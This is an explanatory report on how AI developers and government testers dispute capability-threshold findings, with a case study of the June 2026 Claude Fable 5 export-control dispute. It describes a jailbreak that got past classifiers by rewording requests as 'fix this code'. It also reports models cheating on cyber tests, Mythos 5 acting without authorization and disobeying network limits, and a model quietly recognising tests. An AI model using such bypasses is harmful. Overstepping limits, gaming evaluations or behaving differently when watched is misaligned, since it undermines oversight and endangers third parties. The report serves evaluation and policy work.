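# Resolving disagreements between AI developers and government testers over capability thresholds

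## Thresholds, testers and what a disagreement is about

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must treat an AI model differently, for example by adding stronger safeguards or stopping its training. A conditional halt is a rule that stops or pauses training once someone finds that a model has crossed such a threshold. That finding may come from the developer or from a government tester, a public body that evaluates AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two can reach different findings about the same model, which became a practical problem in June 2026 with a dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. As of December 2026, no binding international rule halts training at a capability threshold, but the thresholds and tests that such a rule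 would need do exist, mostly because developers wrote them for their own use.

### What a threshold looks like and how people test for it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, provides a typical example from biology. A model reaches its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. A model reaches the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, if it can substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

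Cyber thresholds can be looser. The nonprofit evaluator METR compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of them, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model's abilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Almost any good programming model could facilitate some threat, so a tester has to decide how much help is enough to cross the threshold.

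Neither company's threshold contains a number, so testers look for something they can measure. They usually choose uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 35 of another 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and somebody still has to judge whether that is "significant" help.

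The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures its biology threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A tester who lets the comparison group use today's chatbots will measure a smaller uplift than one who uses any of these baselines.

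Developers combine trials on people with tests of the model alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. In all such tests, testers have to bring out the model's full ability using prompts, tools, a computing budget and sometimes extra training. This is called elicitation, and if it is weak, a capable model gets a low score.

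Testing can start before the model is finished. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later training, reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Engineers save copies of the model during both stages, called checkpoints, from which training can resume. Testers can examine a checkpoint much as they would a finished model, though one saved during pretraining has had little practice at following instructions and needs more elicitation. Companies with published policies typically plan tests during training, before release and after it. In 2024 Anthropic decided to test after every fourfold growth in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) or every six months of later improvements. It had previously tested every three months, but its teams had too little time to improve the tests.

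### Why capability and not only computing power

Computing power is a poor guide to a model's danger, though tying a halt to it would be simpler, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before a training run begins and nobody has to argue about what the model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. A halt that began only above that figure would have missed them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build something dangerous.

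OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss is a concrete number but, as Kaplan pointed out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models pick up many of their practical skills.

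Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that a company could game the limit. Perplexity, the usual way of expressing loss, is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would catch that trick, but the three think subtler ones probably exist. They also find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, though Pachocki had not named one.

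A capability threshold covers these gaps because it refers to the dangerous ability, whatever mix of computing power and clever training produced it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" in the same terms, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. But capability is harder for a regulator to measure than computing power or loss. Testers can still use those measures to decide when to look, but a decision to stop on grounds of capability requires judgment, and two competent testers may disagree.

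### Who promises to pause, and who decides

The developer bases its position on its own safety framework, a published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

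Some of these clauses are quite firm. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. G42 promised to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it could not secure the model to the required level. Meta promised to pause while investigating any model that appeared to uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that the company's policy contained a commitment to pause until it was rewritten in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It commits to delaying development "as needed" if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and its own measures fall short of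 theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does want to slow it down, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The company makes the final decision. At OpenAI, under the framework current in late 2025, an internal safety group made recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. They need approval from the board and a separate trust only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to publish their disagreement but gives them no veto.

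*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies hedged on major steps such as pausing, with phrases like "may consider", and often left unclear who had the final say. This vagueness would often make it hard for a government tester to hold a developer to its own pause clause.

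An international body would be a third party, but it is still hypothetical. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China. If several governments agreed on a common halt, each would have reason to distrust a finding that came only from another country's developer or tester.

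### The four combinations of findings

With two testers and a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes.

| Developer's finding | Government tester's finding | Position under a conditional halt |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Crossed | Training stops, and the parties turn to the conditions for resuming it |
| Not crossed | Not crossed | Training continues |
| Not crossed | Crossed | The government tester's finding calls for a halt that the developer considers unnecessary |
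| Crossed | Not crossed | The developer reports a crossing that the government tester did not find |

If the developer and the government tester give different answers to the same question, one of them has made a mistake. The mistake may be a false alarm, which is a finding that a model crossed a threshold when it had not, or a missed crossing, which is the opposite. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and money and may give its rivals an advantage, while a missed crossing puts everyone else at risk. This difference is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone. Agreement does not prove that a finding is right, since two testers who use the same weak test can miss the same crossing.

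Real findings are also less clear-cut than those in the table. Testers often conclude that a threshold crossing is plausible, or that they cannot rule one out, so a conditional halt needs a rule, set in advance, for whether such findings trigger it.

### What the parties may be disagreeing about

The simplest dispute is over the test result. One laboratory reports that the model completed a task and the other that it failed, perhaps because one put more effort into elicitation. This is a question of fact that further testing can in principle answer.

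Other disagreements would remain even if the measurement were perfect. Both sides may accept that novices did better in a simulation and still disagree about whether those novices could build a weapon, which would also take equipment, materials and practical skill that the simulation leaves out. Meta's framework allows for this gap by having the company look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe after a model succeeds at a threat scenario. More data does not always help. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to confidential data but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

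The parties can agree about the danger and still disagree about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR is a private organisation, but a government tester could easily end up in the same position. If the rule requires training to halt at the threshold, training stops even though both sides think the present risk is low.

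Whether that threshold has been crossed can also depend heavily on its wording. One of the two ways to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the threshold is about 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). The company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed.

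The outcome depends on definitions when a developer is this close to the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. In November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that the company will "observe or expect". A government tester that examined only the released model would have reported that the threshold had not been met.

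The parties may also disagree about whether to count safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep users away from a model's dangerous abilities. Amazon re-evaluates a model after applying safeguards and withholds it if they prove inadequate. xAI's release test in biology and chemistry requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures how often the model refuses and gives little information about what it knows. A government tester who removes the safeguards, or gets past them with a jailbreak, may conclude that the model is dangerous while the developer considers the product safe, and each may be right about what it tested. A well-drafted threshold would specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards.

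### Halting a release and halting training

Current practice mostly concerns release. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before deployment at its "High" capability level, but during development only at the higher "Critical" level. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. A month earlier, the company had acknowledged that rules against dangerous deployment might need to be accompanied by rules on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Exceptions include the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

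A conditional halt applies to training, so rules written for releases fit it poorly. The developer and tester are disagreeing about an unfinished checkpoint, whose abilities may be hard to elicit and will probably grow. A finding that the checkpoint has not crossed the threshold therefore goes out of date as training continues. A finding that it has crossed lasts longer, but the developer can object that the tester's extra training created the ability.

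The model also has no public users yet. Filters on a chat product may resolve a disagreement about release, but they don't prevent someone from stealing the model from the company's servers. They also don't address internal use, where a company uses a model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. The threshold for automated AI research mostly concerns this internal use, which delaying release would not affect.

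Delays matter more when the disputed model is still being trained. A developer can hold back a finished model, unchanged, while the parties argue. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. METR's view that a crossing was plausible concerned models as they stood on July 15, 2026, and it appeared sixteen weeks later, on November 5. If the dispute had been about a training run still in progress, the model would have changed by then, and the reviewers' finding would have applied only to an old checkpoint, if the developer had kept one.

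## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the newly released Claude Fable 5 was too dangerous for public use, and they had no agreed procedure for settling this. The government first restricted the model, and the two sides then negotiated for eighteen days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The dispute was about the model's safeguards and who could use it, and neither side proposed halting training. The case is therefore only indirectly relevant to conditional halts, but it shows what each side treated as evidence of danger.

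### The release and the export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and block the answers. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be able to use hacking capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public.

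A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval.

But relations were already poor. Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. After officials approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic told the officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

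The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and then the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

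At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An Anthropic source told Axios that the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. In three calls with senior officials, Amodei argued that a narrow bypass did not carry the same risk as one that removed all the guardrails, but he did not persuade them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

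The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

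### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, gave the most detailed independent description of Amazon's report. Anthropic shared the report with her and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

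By her account, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's Opus model to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 declined, but complied once they reworded the request as "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps.

A model has to find a flaw in code before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a harmless-sounding request to fix code to search for weaknesses in somebody else's software. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) makes this point but also notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous skill, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into a complete attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the main worry was "proofs of concept", which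 show that a flaw can be exploited and which security teams use routinely.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, said the company had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement omitted this, though it was the part of the report closest to an actual attack.

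### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence was that other models could do the same things. It reported that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If an attacker could get the same result from a model already on the market, the bypass had provided no uplift in that case.

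The comparison is good evidence about the tasks in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted. A task that even a small model can do is too easy to show how much more a strong model could do with the same technique. To rule out a larger danger, testers would have to try the technique on problems that only Mythos can solve.

Anthropic had some evidence on this wider question. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

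The company also said that Amazon's technique had only unblocked requests within a "safety margin". The company had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very safe to get through. On this view, the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that the classifiers were blocking out of caution, and still could not access the dangerous abilities.

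Many security experts agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They named several other models that could review code in a similar way, and argued that the controls would take good tools away from defenders. The signatories knew a lot about what such models can do, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Their support is therefore little evidence of whether the report contained something worse than she and Anthropic described.

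### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's "AI czar", gave the administration's side in a June 13 post. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises it. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was hard to describe as anything but serious.

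This argument has some force. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, the public's protection depended on Fable's safeguards, and officials had good reason to treat a reported flaw in them as urgent until someone had established its extent. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic objected that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases by frontier developers if the government applied the same standard to everyone. An administration official replied that other models did not pose the same threat because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic was comparing what the jailbreak had produced with what weaker models could produce, while the officials were comparing the underlying models. Both comparisons could be correct, but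 neither showed how much of Mythos's ability an attacker could reach through the jailbreak.

Officials also criticised Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the president's June 2 executive order on advanced AI. Another official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The company had said at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. It believed that every developer shared this limitation and that it could manage the problem by making serious jailbreaks expensive and monitoring for them.

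The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially called this "not a real issue" and said it would do nothing. A source close to the company said it never refused to fix anything. These accounts are easier to reconcile if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model rather than to fix the problem. The administration says officials spent hours that Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic could not realistically have built and tested a new safeguard within the 90-minute deadline, so withdrawal was the only way to comply in time. The first source told Axios that there would have been no controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

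The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic was arguing against only part of the government's case.

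It is also unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed addressing. Neither official said when the tests took place or what the results were, and less than a day separated Jassy's conversations on Thursday from the demand on Friday afternoon.

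### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. Press accounts said that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick, asking whether the ability in question was unique to Anthropic's models and what criteria he would use to lift the restriction. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains the letter. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that officials had told Anthropic only that the restrictions would end once the government's security concerns were addressed.

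The talks became more technical. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists, and Amodei was less involved. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company arrived hoping to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA found those changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one, and for a time some were satisfied while the Pentagon and the NSA were not.

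Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US institutions. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, but the government had approved each of its users. A second letter, on June 30, removed the licence requirement for both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

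The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. However, it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

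Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure counts against her first prediction, although it applies only to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one. The increase in false positives supports her second.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it published no scores or methods from those tests. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why CAISI had asked for more changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this particular weakness fixed. A published finding from CAISI would have made this clearer.

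The rest of the settlement concerned future models. In exchange for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own announcement listed four broader commitments:

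- It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- It will notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

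Nobody ruled on who had been right. Anthropic continued to describe the jailbreak as minor, and Kessler continued to defend the order. The parties could reach a deal without agreeing on this because the dispute was about safeguards, and Anthropic could tolerate adding another one. A new filter would seldom settle a dispute over a model still in training. The models also stayed offline throughout the talks, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to accept the government's terms whatever it thought of the evidence.

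### A scale for jailbreak severity

The June dispute was difficult partly because the industry had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic outlined four criteria on June 30 and published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
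|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
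| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and assessors don't score the other three criteria.

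Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero even if the model behaved identically. A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

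If one accepts Anthropic's comparison tests, the Amazon technique scores CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. It would get that score even though the key prompt was only three words long. Officials who worried about the technique's access to Mythos would probably have disputed the zero. The scale would still have helped by moving the argument from whether the jailbreak was "serious" to which tasks and rival models belonged in the comparison. But the scale, which Anthropic calls an early draft, doesn't say who decides when a company and a government give different scores.

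*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on June 26 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar scale but would have public bodies apply it. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them against models from across the industry and assess their severity. Government testers would therefore make the comparison that Anthropic made for itself in June. Three of the proposed criteria resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and extended autonomous work. The government would match its response to the severity, from requesting a patch to cutting off public access.

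## Why two tests of the same model disagree

During the June dispute, neither the government nor Anthropic published its tests of Fable 5 in enough detail for outsiders to compare them. Better-documented tests from 2025 and 2026 show that two competent, careful and honest testers can reach opposite findings about the same model. They may have tested it under different conditions or used a faulty or very short test, or the model may have recognised the test. They may also agree on every score but disagree about what the scores mean.

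### Different versions and different conditions

The two sides may have tested different checkpoints. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models would sabotage safety research. They tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 rather than the version Anthropic released. A correct result for the snapshot may not hold for the released version.

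Two tests of the same checkpoint can also disagree because they use different safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes its cyber tests as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 this way in July 2026, and the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic said the protections on its commercial systems would have flagged the behaviour, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Anthropic's claim was about the product it sells, whereas AISI was reporting on the model itself. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI also switched off the filters when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

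Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. AISI had given its test agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on that access, and resumed most testing around October 1, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model tested in October could therefore score lower than an equally capable one tested in June.

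The software around the model, called a harness, can also change the score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common thresholds across companies, gives an example from CyberGym, a benchmark built on real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the benchmark in the company's own harness. The best result in the original 2025 study, on all 1,507 tasks, was about 20%. The two scores don't show how much of the gap comes from a newer model, an easier subset or a better harness.

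Elicitation effort often depends on money. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a tester pays for each one. On TLO, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI uses for testing, performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A developer who stopped at 10 million tokens and a government tester who paid for 100 million could both report their results honestly and still disagree about whether a model can finish the attack. Without a plateau, there is no obvious point at which either has measured the model's full ability, so a threshold has to specify a budget.

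### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Two tests of a model may disagree because it has already seen the answers to one of them. Developers train on huge amounts of internet text, which can include public test questions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Top scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, have reached about 93%. Suppose a developer reports that score and a government tester gets 60% on unpublished challenges. The gap could come from leaked answers or from the unpublished challenges being harder. To find out, the testers would need new questions as difficult as Cybench's.

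Sometimes two tests disagree because a task is broken. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of AISI's July challenges contained a configuration error. The instructions forbade models from using a network they needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway. A more obedient model would have failed the challenge, and a tester who counted only completed challenges would have mistaken its obedience for a lack of skill.

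Cheating can also make two tests disagree. In an analysis of its cyber evaluations, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. An automatic grader that checks only for the right answer would count a successful cheat as a pass, while a person reading the transcript might not. It isn't always obvious how to score a cheat, since breaking into the test's own infrastructure may also take hacking skill.

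### What ten attempts can establish

Chance alone can lead two testers to disagree about whether a model meets a threshold. GPT-5.5 completed the TLO range in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. If a threshold applied to any model that completes the range at least 40% of the time, GPT-5.5 would seem to be below it and Mythos Preview above it.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed results reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, has these two ends:

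(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For GPT-5.5, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 10, so the formula gives 0.283 ± 0.227, or about 6% to 51%. For Mythos Preview, *p* is 0.6 and the result is 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. Both intervals include 40%, so ten attempts are too few to place either model firmly above or below 40%. The intervals also overlap, and the results don't firmly establish which model is better. The two models tied on the average number of steps completed, at 22 of 32.

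Mythos Preview also had two different results. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported 3 completions in 10 attempts, which is below the 40% line, while the later result of 6 in 10 is above it. A change in the model or the test might explain the difference, but chance alone could too. If the true rate were 45% both times, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

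Anterola and colleagues try to avoid such arguments by setting their lowest cyber threshold at zero. A model would cross it when its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, with the token budget (100 million), harness and number of attempts all fixed in advance. To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to be above zero. But a single success is enough to put it above zero, however many attempts are made. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so two testers running ten attempts each would reach opposite findings nearly half the time. Fixing the conditions in advance is still useful, but the rule also needs many more attempts or a requirement for several completions.

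*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December 2026 two newer models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. Once a model completes a range reliably, small samples are less of a problem, but testers can no longer tell from the range whether the model is slightly or far above the threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

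A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. How often testers detect this recognition depends partly on how they look for it. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. A government tester who can read only the model's written reasoning would miss all of these cases.

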